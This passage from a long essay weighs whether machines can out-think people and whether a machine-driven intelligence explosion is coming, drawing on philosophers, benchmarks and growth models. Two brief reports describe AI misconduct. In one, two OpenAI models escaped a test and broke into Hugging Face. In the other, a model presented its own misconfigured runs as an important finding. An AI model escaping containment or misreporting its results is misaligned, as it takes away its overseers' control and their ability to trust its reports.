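Even so, the gap between 12-fold productivity and less than twofold progress needs explaining. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too pessimistic and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. METR's two figures fall between these positions, if the employees' reports are accurate. The productivity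 figure also covers only the latest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, so some of the effect may not have shown up yet.

Bottlenecks are another explanation. If half of the research process became 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments, did not speed up, the whole process would be about 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely productive researchers would only make it twice as fast. METR says it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but the analysis behind that statement is not public.

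The two explanations lead to different predictions. In the growth model with any positive $f$, each doubling of the percentage growth rate takes half as long as the one before. If the loop was the cause, doubling Anthropic's pace took about a year, and a point on the index always stands for the same percentage gain in $A$, then the next doubling should take about six months and end in the spring of 2027. If half the process cannot speed up, the pace should instead level off at about twice what it was before October 2025.

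## Whether people and computers both think

METR's estimate and the growth models compare people and machines by how much research gets done. A critic could accept all those numbers and still reject the claim that machines will out-think people, arguing that only people think.

The critic's charge is equivocation, which means using a word in two senses as if it had one. A knife and a musical note can both be sharp, but nobody can say which is sharper. As an argument, the charge runs:

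1. To say that one thing out-thinks another is to compare the two at a single activity, thinking.
2. What people do when they think and what computers do when they run are different activities.
3. So no computer can out-think a person, or fail to.

If this argument works, the singularity thesis is confused rather than false, like a forecast that musical notes will one day be sharper than knives. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on what counts as the same activity. Crossing the Atlantic by ship and crossing it by airplane are the same activity if we classify them by where the passengers end up, but different if we classify them by how the passengers get there. The second premise therefore requires a reason to classify thinking by how it happens rather than by what it achieves.

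### The mind as "culture in the brain"

Greenfeld and Simes (2014) wrote *Computers Vs. Humanity* in reply to a symposium that asked whether computers will outcompete us all. They object that the question makes sense only if human minds and computers are essentially comparable.

Greenfeld and Simes begin their argument with the difference between signs and symbols. Animals react to signs, which are physically connected to what they stand for, as a scent is to the prey that left it. People deal mostly in symbols, such as words. A word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, not on its sound, and shifts as people use it. People pass on their ways of life through symbols, a process Greenfeld and Simes call culture. They describe the mind as the same process in a single person, or "culture in the brain".

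Greenfeld and Simes accept that a brain can be compared with a computer, since both handle information from outside and one may do it faster or more accurately. But they hold that the mind is not a brain, so it can't be compared with any computer, however powerful. The human cortex has about ten billion neurons and perhaps a million billion connections, yet these develop with striking regularity in billions of people. They suggest that culture shapes the brain in this way, through a shared symbolic environment.

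Language models complicate this argument. Developers train them on an enormous written record of human culture, and the models learn what a word means largely from the words around it, which is close to how Greenfeld and Simes say symbols work. If a mind is culture in a brain, one could describe a language model as culture in a computer. Greenfeld and Simes wrote before such models existed and limited their verdict to "the present paradigm". They also advised anyone trying to reproduce human intelligence to concentrate on symbols, not hardware. They could still answer that a model holds a copy of the culture without taking part in it, but that answer is harder to give now that people read, correct and build on what machines write.

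Greenfeld and Simes say that computers compete with minds no more than fast trains or cheetahs compete with Shakespeare, and they conclude, "Minds do not do computer-like things, ergo computers cannot outcompete us all." The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because two things that work differently can still compete if they can fill the same role. A train can race a cheetah, and cars replaced most working horses.

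### Searle on computation

Searle goes further and denies that computers compute in their own right. This claim is separate from his better-known argument that a machine could behave just like a person without understanding anything.

A Turing machine writes symbols such as 0 and 1, but Searle observes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that you are unlikely to find any 0s or 1s if you open up a computer. Engineers treat one voltage as a 0 and another as a 1. They could use cogs or water pipes instead, or even cats, mice and cheese, with a cat pulling open a gate as it strains at its leash. So no physical property makes something a 0 unless somebody treats it as one. Searle concludes that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Similarly, we might find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only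 for someone who uses it as one.

According to Searle, a person doing long division consciously follows the rules, and that explains what she writes, while a computer only behaves as if it were following them. If he is right, even division is not something that people and computers both do.

Searle says that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He grants that a stricter definition could probably rule out the wall, for instance by requiring that one state of the program cause the next. But he thinks somebody would still have to interpret the states as symbols, which he considers the deeper problem.

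Suppose human and machine thinking do differ in kind. Searle says nobody claims to be able to make a carburetor out of pigeons because we define carburetors, unlike computers, by their physical effects. But we can define a chip designer by its effects too. A factory makes chips from its plans, and those chips are either faster than the last ones or not. Searle could reply that a chip has a computing speed only relative to its users. Even so, those users can judge the chips by the same standard they apply to chips that people designed.

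In another example, he points out that the word processor he was typing on simulates a typewriter, but no sane person thinks the program explains how typewriters work. That is true, but the example helps his case less than he intended, because word processors replaced typewriters without explaining how they work.

In that paper, Searle argued against the theory that the brain is a digital computer. He applied similar ideas to the singularity debate in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Superintelligent computers, he wrote, would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up by themselves. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes this and replies that the danger comes from what machines do, whether or not they are conscious. Searle concedes much of this point in his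 review. He accepts that appropriate behavior is enough if we want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess, and insists on consciousness only where the worry is about a malicious motive, which he says could not be real without it. An intelligence explosion doesn't require malice, and by Searle's reasoning appropriate behavior seems to be enough for designing a chip, as it is for flying a plane.

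### Noë on tools and their users

The philosopher Alva Noë states the objection most bluntly. "Computers don’t actually do anything," writes Noë, in *Rage against the machine*. They don't write or play, and they don't compute either. If there is any intelligence near a pencil, a map or a calculator, it belongs to the people who invented it and use it, and he sees no difference with digital tools. Computers make moves in games that people have set up, but they have no concerns of their own and "make no new games". (Noë traces human concerns to the way the world keeps disturbing us.)

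Accepting this description does not change the forecast. If computers do nothing, then a company that uses them to produce a better model every month has done all the work itself, but its competitors still fall behind just as quickly.

Noë's remark about new games is more useful because it is about something machines might be unable to do. Riemer and Peter make a related point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They write that an agent has no goal inside it, so the surrounding software has to keep the goal and feed it back to the model on every cycle. Good's loop would include a human step if people had to supply a new aim for each round of improvement, but they only have to state the aim of building a better successor once. Deciding which problems to work on along the way is harder, and researchers can test how well machines do that.

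### The functional reply

Turing anticipated the equivocation charge. In 1950 he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. He also considered whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does" (quoted in Fraser, 2026, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*). Turing thought this possibility need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well.

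Noë objects that making the players type disguises their voices but also leaves out most of what talking involves. A Turing machine can only take in and put out symbols from a finite list. Typed text fits that requirement, but Noë argues that live speech, which he compares to dancing, does not. This is a fair criticism of the game as a test of whether machines could share in human conversation. It matters less to the singularity thesis, because the work in Good's loop is largely code, proofs, circuit layouts and research papers, which people type anyway.

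Another drawback of the game for this purpose is that it rewards imitation. According to Fraser, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that a program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble" to pass. A machine that proved hard theorems in seconds would be recognized as a machine, so a designer who wanted it to win would have to make it slower and worse. A better functional standard is how well a machine does the work, regardless of how closely it resembles a person doing it.

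Fraser, a cardiologist, rejects the functional sense. He writes of AI systems, "They do not think; they compute." He accepts that a machine may be more efficient than a person at a particular task, but says it cannot surpass general human intelligence. However, much of his evidence concerns performance. ChatGPT produced a picture of a human heart with six chambers. Researchers trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. The network evidently relied on accidental patterns in the data. If such mistakes are evidence that software does not think, better performance should be evidence that it does. A critic who believes the process is of the wrong kind shouldn't count either as evidence.

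Defenders of the functional sense often use the airplane as an example. Birds fly mainly by flapping. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls a fixed wing with propellers "alien flying" because this mode of flight was unknown in nature. English speakers still say that airplanes fly. They don't say that ships swim, although ships cross the sea as fish do. Whether we extend a verb from animals to machines seems to be partly an accident of language, and we can learn nothing from it about what the machines can do.

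But the functional sense leaves open which abilities to compare. An airliner flies faster and carries more than any bird, but it can't land on a twig, find its own fuel or reproduce. Whether it out-flies a swallow depends on which of these abilities we care about. We likewise have to specify which mental abilities we mean when we say that a machine can "out-think" a person.

### Mathematics done differently

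The mathematical physicist David Ruelle tried to imagine a similarly alien kind of thinking in mathematics. At a time when computers did almost nothing creative in the subject, Ruelle (2013), in *Post-Human Mathematics*, predicted that if they ever did think, their thinking would be very unlike ours. He relied on a comparison by John von Neumann, who found that the brain is slow, prone to error, short of memory and highly parallel, while computers are fast and reliable, with large memories, but usually not very parallel. (The last contrast has faded, since the chips that run today's models do a great many calculations at once.)

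Ruelle thinks that the weaknesses of the brain have shaped human mathematics. People can keep only a few lines in view at a time, so they divide long proofs into small lemmas and invent definitions that keep their statements short. A computer could handle a hundred thousand pages as one piece.

Ruelle compares the belief in a unique human creativity with vitalism, the old doctrine that living matter contains a special principle. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius thought that organic compounds contained a vital force. Then Friedrich Wöhler synthesized urea in 1828, and Adolf Kolbe synthesized acetic acid in 1845. Laboratories usually make such compounds differently from how living things do, but urea is the same substance either way. The analogy suits mathematics because proofs, like compounds, can be compared regardless of how they were made. If people and computers accept the same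 axioms and rules of logic, as Ruelle assumes, a proof counts as a proof however its author found it.

Ruelle suggested that a creative computer might prove an interesting theorem with a proof that no human could follow. It might also prove an important theorem whose statement nobody could understand, though people would see its value from the familiar conjectures it settled. Or it might answer our questions efficiently in a way that had no recognizable structure, and people would then watch it as a chimpanzee might watch a scientist reading a book on advanced algebra.

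The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a partial test. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that it first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At fifty lines a page, it went from about 350,000 pages to about 1,500. No human could have read all of the original, which was longer than the text Ruelle had imagined, but a determined team could read the shorter version. Line counts exaggerate how strange the proof is, because human proofs also become much longer in Lean. The theorem itself is not alien, since Riemann stated it in 1859.

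This is also a clear case of comparing people and computers despite a difference in process. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and one of them succeeded with Claude's help. People could see that without deciding whether Claude thinks. Ruelle does not find the differences reassuring. In his chimpanzee scenario, the two kinds of thinking are as different as they could be, and he says the superiority of human intelligence would then be "strongly challenged".

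### Good's steps without the word "think"

Good didn't use the word "think" in his five steps, but one can ask how much of his argument still holds if "intellectual activities" means only solving problems and designing machines.

| Good's step | After the replacement | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities | The machine far surpasses any person at solving problems and designing machines | Still a definition, and an easier one to test |
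| 2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity | The definition already includes it | Good no longer needs this step |
| 3. The machine could design better machines | The same | Follows as before |
| 4. An explosion leaves human intelligence far behind | An explosion leaves human problem-solving and design far behind | Still needs a premise about the size of the gains, and covers less of the mind |
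| 5. The machine is the last invention people need ever make, if it is docile | It is the last machine people need design, if they can control it | No longer covers inventions such as laws, customs and new forms of art |

The self-improvement loop still works, as it does when Chalmers replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity. But the replacement steps don't support any conclusion about the machines' inner lives. They don't imply that the machines understand anything, that they would be worthy successors to humanity, or that anyone should care about their welfare. The charge of equivocation is justified against someone who moves from "it designs better chips than we do" to "it is a greater mind than ours".

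### Bundles of abilities

The weak form of the objection is that intelligence has no single scale. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals. Every living species is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so none ranks above another. Likewise, he says, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, sometimes for years, which no human could do.

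Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of different abilities, each with its own scale, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects many new kinds of mind to appear, and compares this to the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly about 540 million years ago, rather than to a nuclear explosion. Riemer and Peter share his view that there is "no single ladder", and they say the question of whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute".

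The disagreement becomes clearer with a little algebra. Let $a_i(x)$ be the score of $x$ on ability $i$. Any single index of intelligence has to weigh the abilities against one another, for example by adding them up:

$$I(x)=\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x)$$

Here the weights $w_i$ are positive numbers that somebody has to choose. If a machine beats a person on every ability, it has the higher index whatever the weights are. If each beats the other at something, some choice of weights puts the person ahead and another puts the machine ahead. Here is an invented example:

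| | Proving theorems | Designing chips | Folding laundry | Average | Average if laundry counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 50 | 80 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Present machine | 95 | 60 | 20 | 58.3 | 48.8 |
| Later machine | 97 | 75 | 85 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

Kelly is right about the present machine, because its rank relative to a person depends on how much weight we give to doing laundry. But he is wrong about the later machine, which surpasses the person however we weight their abilities, even though nobody has found a single true scale of intelligence. We also compare people without such a scale. Ruelle notes that Riemann's complete works fill one slim volume, while Alexander Grothendieck's fill many thousands of pages. He doesn't say which was the greater mathematician, but he estimates that each contributed as much as ten to a hundred members of a good academy of sciences.

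Beating people at everything is a demanding requirement. If a machine had an even chance of surpassing us at each of ten unrelated abilities, its chance of surpassing us at all ten would be about one in a thousand. Dividing intelligence into more abilities makes complete superiority look less likely. But abilities are related, and developers work hardest on some of those where their models are behind.

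Kelly also argues that engineering trade-offs will keep any single machine from beating us at everything. A mind built to do everything, like a Swiss Army knife, would do many things passably and none of them very well. That prediction has not held up. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in some important areas. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed. A full toolbox costs more than a Swiss Army knife but does every job better, and a company can use many specialized machines on one project.

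### Epoch's test of two tied models

Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. If machine intelligence had a single scale and the index measured it, the two models should be about equally good at most other work.

Epoch also tests models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders check each result against the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of those standards, and that only 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

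Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two models tied on the index. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was higher on the index. So the gap between two models on the index can differ from the gap between them at work.

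None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. This result slightly understates the models' abilities, because Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

The ranking also changes with the kind of work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional assignments and had more than twice Fable's pass rate on a legal benchmark. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds Astra very good at extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted.

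These results support Kelly's view that intelligence is a bundle of abilities. They don't support his further claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, or Riemer and Peter's claim that the question makes no sense. Epoch's graders applied the standards they use for people to machines, and got usable answers because they asked about one task at a time.

### The abilities that matter for designing machines

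Good's loop requires machines to be better than people only at the abilities used to design machines. In the invented table, the present machine is already better than people at designing chips, and its trouble with laundry doesn't affect the loop.

The abilities a machine needs to improve itself don't all improve together. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks that treats chip design, hardware design, software engineering and recursive self-improvement as separate fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Yet it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to a statement that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a machine lacks one of the necessary abilities, people still have to do that part of the work,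 and the machine can't improve itself faster than they do it.

So a critic who relies on the unevenness of machine intelligence should look for gaps in research ability, and Epoch found some. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. In the November round, models working on research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. This is roughly what we would expect if Noë is right that machines make no new games.

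It is much less clear that the gap is permanent. Between the October and November rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's didn't change.

### Three questions for any alleged difference

Three questions help assess any claim that people and machines differ in kind: whether the difference is real, whether engineers could remove it, and which premise of the singularity argument it would refute.

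Riemer and Peter claim that models can't learn while they run. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Riemer and Peter point out that the model was unchanged afterwards. This difference from people is real for the models now in use, but Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could change. It doesn't refute any step in Good's argument, though it might slow his loop down if a researcher who starts each project from scratch does worse research.

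People often skip the question of whether a difference between human and machine thinking would affect the singularity argument. The argument requires that people and machines be comparable at some kind of work, that machines become better than people at designing machines, and that the gains carry over from each machine to the next. The forecasts also require all this to happen quickly. A difference can be real and permanent without affecting any of these conditions. For example, a machine can't have a human childhood, but it would take a further argument to show that designing chips requires one.

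The second question is partly about timing. A difference that engineers could remove in twenty years does not weaken Good's conclusion, but it is a serious objection to a forecast for 2027.

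## Whether isolation separates computers from people

Isolation can mean having no contact with the world while working, or having no contact with other minds. A hermit in the woods is isolated in the second sense. A server in a data center is isolated in the first, because it has no eyes or hands, even though it exchanges messages with other computers all day. Critics who call computers isolated may mean either one, and the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about the singularity thesis.

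### A Turing machine with an open window

The philosopher Jack Copeland makes the argument about contact with the world. A Turing machine, the idealized computer with a tape and a table of rules, works only on what was on its tape when it started. Copeland and Sylvan point out in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine* that it accepts no input while it runs, whereas a brain takes in sights and sounds the whole time. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland considers it conceivable that the brain is a type of computer that no Turing machine can match.

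Copeland proposes an alternative, the coupled Turing machine, which is an ordinary Turing machine with one or more input channels that each deliver a stream of symbols to the tape during the computation. It may also have output channels. Turing himself considered such machines in 1948 while discussing how a machine might learn. Cash machines and air traffic control systems are everyday examples. Isolation is therefore a property of one mathematical model, and many real computers, including those that run AI agents, don't fit that model.

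Copeland and Sylvan prove that a coupled machine can write a sequence that no isolated Turing machine can. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could list all possible programs in order, but no list can contain all the infinite decimals. Some numbers therefore have a sequence of digits that no program can produce. Suppose the digits of such a number arrive one at a time on a coupled machine's input channel, and the machine doubles each one. If the number began 0.4718, the machine would write 8, 14, 2, 16 and so on. No isolated Turing machine could write this entire sequence, because a program could then produce the number's digits by halving each entry.

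The proof is correct, but the machine in it performs no operation more complex than doubling. Everything beyond Turing's limit comes in through the channel, and the proof requires a machine that never stops and a world that supplies an uncomputable stream. Teuscher and Sipper (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, add that nobody has built a machine that exceeds Turing's limit.

Their main reply to Copeland, a simpler one, is that if the input stream is finite, somebody can write all of it on the tape before the machine starts, and an ordinary Turing machine will then do the same work. Anything with a finite life span, including a person, handles only a finite amount of input. Copeland and Sylvan had already granted the point for any coupled machine that eventually halts.

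Teuscher and Sipper then imagine recording all of a person's inputs and outputs over a lifetime, and ask whether a Turing machine could produce the same outputs from those inputs. They leave the question open. For a single recorded life the answer is trivially yes, because a long enough table could list every input beside the output that followed. But the table would not include what the person would have answered if someone had asked a different question.

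### When the input depends on the output

In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (1996), Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that Turing machines take no input from the outside world while they compute. He says that nobody can drive home from work by following a procedure that takes in no new information along the way.

Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, describe a car that has to steer itself across town. If it must have all its input before it sets off, it needs a map that includes every pothole and grain of sand, an exact forecast of the wind, and the future movements of every pedestrian and driver. Goldin and Wegner call it fatalism to assume that anyone could compute all this. The problem becomes solvable if the car has a camera. If the camera is replaced with a recording of the road, the car will usually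 go wrong, because once it has drifted a little to the left, the recording no longer matches the view from the windshield.

In symbols, let $i_t$ be the input at step $t$, $o_t$ the output, and $w_t$ whatever else is going on in the world. Then

$$o_t=f(i_1,\dots,i_t),\qquad i_{t+1}=g(o_1,\dots,o_t,w_t)$$

where $f$ is the machine's rule and $g$ is the way the world responds. To write $i_2$ on the tape beforehand, somebody has to know what the machine will do at the first step and how the world will react. In general the full tape is available only after the drive is over. Teuscher and Sipper's reply misses this. It is true that a finite input stream fits on a tape, but in a task like driving nobody has the stream until the machine has acted.

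Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, defend Turing with a procedure that engineers have long used for testing. An engineer records every keystroke that a computer receives during its working life, then feeds the recording to an identical computer running the same program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, so a Turing machine could follow any rules that an interactive computer follows. That seems right, but the recording exists only because the first computer interacted live with somebody, and a computer steering a car home today could not rely on inputs recorded yesterday.

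The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Petters and Jung (2024), in a preprint on Turing machines and cognitive science, accept that interaction does not change which functions are computable. They argue that interaction still matters to psychology, because a creature whose actions determine what it senses next can behave in ways that never appear when an experimenter presents stimuli in a fixed order.

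In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines spending a decade arguing that Turing's theory is incomplete because Turing machines can't toast bread. The parody works against the claim that interaction refutes Turing, but less well against the point about driving, since toasting bread does require a toaster.

None of this separates people from computers. Goldin and Wegner's example of a system that must keep looking at the road is a computer. Live input does differ from prerecorded input, but engineers can give a computer live input by connecting a camera, and they have done so many times.

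Another of Wegner's examples is less favorable to machines. Someone who knows no chess can play two masters at once by relaying each master's moves to the other, and will score half the points. To each opponent, this player looks like a master. A system connected to the world can therefore seem to have an ability that belongs to something it is connected to.

### What a closed machine can find out

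Cockshott and Michaelson concede one practical difference between open and closed machines. They rely on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who measured the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a computer starts with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds $2^{19}$ bits (about half a million), and receives no input, its disk and output combined can never contain more than $2^{19}+1$ bits of information, however long it runs. It could fill the disk with digits of π, which look random, but they contain little information by this measure because a short program can print them. A computer that receives input from keyboards and networks does not have this limit.

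This limit applies to facts about the world. A closed machine can't discover the melting point of a new alloy unless the answer follows from what was on the chip. Proofs do follow from what a machine starts with. By Chaitin's measure, a theorem adds almost no information to the axioms, because a short program could list every theorem they imply, given unlimited time. Mathematicians may still need a century to find a particular theorem. Isolation therefore limits a machine severely in chemistry but hardly at all in mathematics. Designing computers involves both kinds of work, because it requires algorithms and factories.

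### The embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, is interested in isolation from other minds. In Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, he argues that the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence is a ratio, which he calls the embodiment factor:

$$\text{embodiment factor}=\frac{\text{compute power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

An entity with a high embodiment factor computes far more than it can ever tell anyone. An extreme case would be a mind that thinks and can't communicate at all, which Lawrence describes as locked in. At the other extreme, an entity that shares everything it computes is hardly distinct from whatever it shares with, and might as well be a sensor. His figures from 2017 are:

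| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 gigaflops ($10^{10}$ operations a second) | 1 exaflop ($10^{18}$ operations a second) |
| Communicating | 1 gigabit a second ($10^9$ bits) | 100 bits a second |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about $10^{16}$ |

Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels and a computer to a go-kart with a small engine and tires that suit it.

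The inputs are very rough. The exaflop is an estimate of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain, and a simulation may need far more operations than the brain does. Lawrence's source for human communication gives 60 bits a second, which he rounds up, and he leaves out faces, gestures and pictures. The ratio also isn't a pure number, because it divides operations by bits. But the direction of the difference seems safe, because even if the figure for the brain is a million times too high, a person's factor is still $10^{10}$, a billion times the computer's.

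Lawrence now usually expresses the factor as the time an entity would need to communicate one second's worth of its computing. In his lecture notes *R255*, he takes an English word to carry about 12 bits, so a person speaking 160 words a minute communicates about 2,000 bits a minute. The table he used in a July 2026 talk gives 20 minutes for a computer, 5 billion years for a person, and 15 trillion years for Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French editor who was almost completely paralyzed.

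These numbers are not quite consistent. At the rates in the table, a speaker would need about 1 billion years to report $10^{18}$ operations, and Bauby would need about 320 billion. The lecture notes also mention a brain-sized computer that does 16 billion billion calculations a second. That figure gives 15 billion years for the speaker and 5 trillion for Bauby, so the 5 and the 15 in the table were probably swapped. Nobody's argument depends on which version is right, because in all of them a person who spent the whole history of complex life describing one second of thought would not finish.

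A machine's embodiment factor also depends heavily on the channel it uses. Lawrence's figure of a gigabit a second is for a cable between computers. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion operations for each token it writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the model's embodiment factor is about $10^{10}$ when it communicates in text. AI agents that work together by writing to one another are therefore much more locked in than Lawrence's desktop computer, but far less so than people.

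Counting bits leaves out what the listener already knows. Lawrence retells a scene that the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He goes into the kitchen to make her favorite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realizes he knows her mother has died. The sound of the kettle conveys perhaps one bit. Lawrence thinks people developed such detailed models of one another because they can say so little, and that much of what we admire in human culture comes from this.

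"Machines are isolated from world, but integrated with other machines," while people are integrated with the world but isolated from one another, according to a summary of one of Lawrence's talks in *Community Insights*, from Founders at the University of Cambridge. This fairly describes a weather computer, but it is too tidy for an agent with access to cameras and websites, and for people, who have schools and libraries. The contrast in how machines and people connect with their own kind holds up better than the contrast in how they connect with the world, because even with schooling, one person cannot copy what another knows.

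### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes brains as "mortal" computers in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware and dies with it. A younger brain can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, and Hinton writes that "education is a slow and painful process."

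Digital models can share what they learn more directly than people can, because developers can run exact copies on different machines. Suppose a weight in a network is 0.50 and three copies read different data. Separately, their training would change the weight by +0.03 in the first copy, −0.01 in the second and +0.04 in the third. Instead, all three copies apply the average change, +0.02, which sets the weight to 0.52. They update every other weight the same way, so each copy benefits from data it never read. The method works because a given weight does the same job in every copy, whereas no connection in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

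In a June 2026 podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share information. A gigabit line would take 17 minutes to send that much, while a person talking nonstop at 2,000 bits a minute would need about 950 years.

A Korean reply to Hinton, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), accuses him of misleading the public. Hinton has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. But deployed models don't learn in real time, so when one copy handles a difficult conversation in one data center, the other copies learn nothing from it. The article also raises the question of what happens when training on one copy's data would increase a weight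 and training on another's would decrease it.

The objection about conflicting changes is weaker than the one about timing. If training on one copy's data would change a weight by +0.03 and training on another's would change it by −0.03, the average is zero and the weight stays the same, which is reasonable when the evidence is divided. The objection about timing is correct, since copies now share what they learn in this way mainly while a developer is training a model. But that is enough for Good's loop, because each round produces a new model. The limit would be a problem only for a forecast that assumed machines already pool their experience from hour to hour.

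This enormous difference between people and computers supports the singularity thesis, although critics want to use it against the thesis. If machines can share what they learn millions of times faster than people can, a community of machine researchers should waste less effort than a human one, as Solomonoff expected in 1985. Lawrence thinks that fears of a superhuman machine are misplaced, but he wrote in 2017 that efficient sharing was already letting machines overtake people at many tasks.

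Machines that pool everything may spread a mistake as efficiently as a discovery. Lawrence remarks that people have to build their own models of the world because they lack the bandwidth to consult a common one. Separate models can make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model have the same 60% chance but always agree, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The gap is smaller in practice, because people share many errors and copies of a model vary somewhat, since chance affects which tokens they write. Still, a laboratory that ran only one model would have to find some other source of disagreement.

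### Bauby and the McGill students

Bauby's case comes closest to testing Lawrence's ratio in a person. He was the editor of French *Elle* when a stroke in 1995, at the age of 43, left him able to move only his left eyelid. He then wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking. According to Lawrence's lecture notes, the work took ten months at four hours a day, and each word took two minutes. At 12 bits a word, Bauby communicated 6 bits a minute, about a three-hundredth of an ordinary speaker's rate.

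Bauby's embodiment factor had therefore risen more than three hundredfold, almost overnight. If this ratio determined how a mind thinks, we would expect his book to show some sign of the change, but readers find a witty and recognizably human mind. Lawrence himself says that Bauby thought as fast as anyone and could put more thought into each word. This counts against the claim that the ratio is the fundamental difference between people and machines. A defender could reply that a factor of three hundred is tiny compared with the factor of $10^{15}$ between people and computers, and that Bauby's mind had formed during 43 years of ordinary conversation. He could also still see and hear, and people came to talk to him, so he was isolated only in what he could express.

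In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal tried the opposite arrangement, reducing sensory input. Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) described the experiment in *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*. They paid 22 male students $20 a day, then good pay, to lie on a comfortable bed in a small lighted room for as long as they could stand it. The students wore translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves with cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. A foam pillow around the head and the hum of machinery masked most other sounds. The students got up only to eat and use the toilet.

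Many of the students had planned to use the time to think about their work, such as by reviewing their studies or planning an essay, but they had trouble concentrating on anything for long and let their minds drift. During the isolation, they did worse than a comparison group on simple mental tests. Many began to hallucinate, seeing anything from dots and patterns to whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels with sacks over their shoulders. Most gave up within two or three days.

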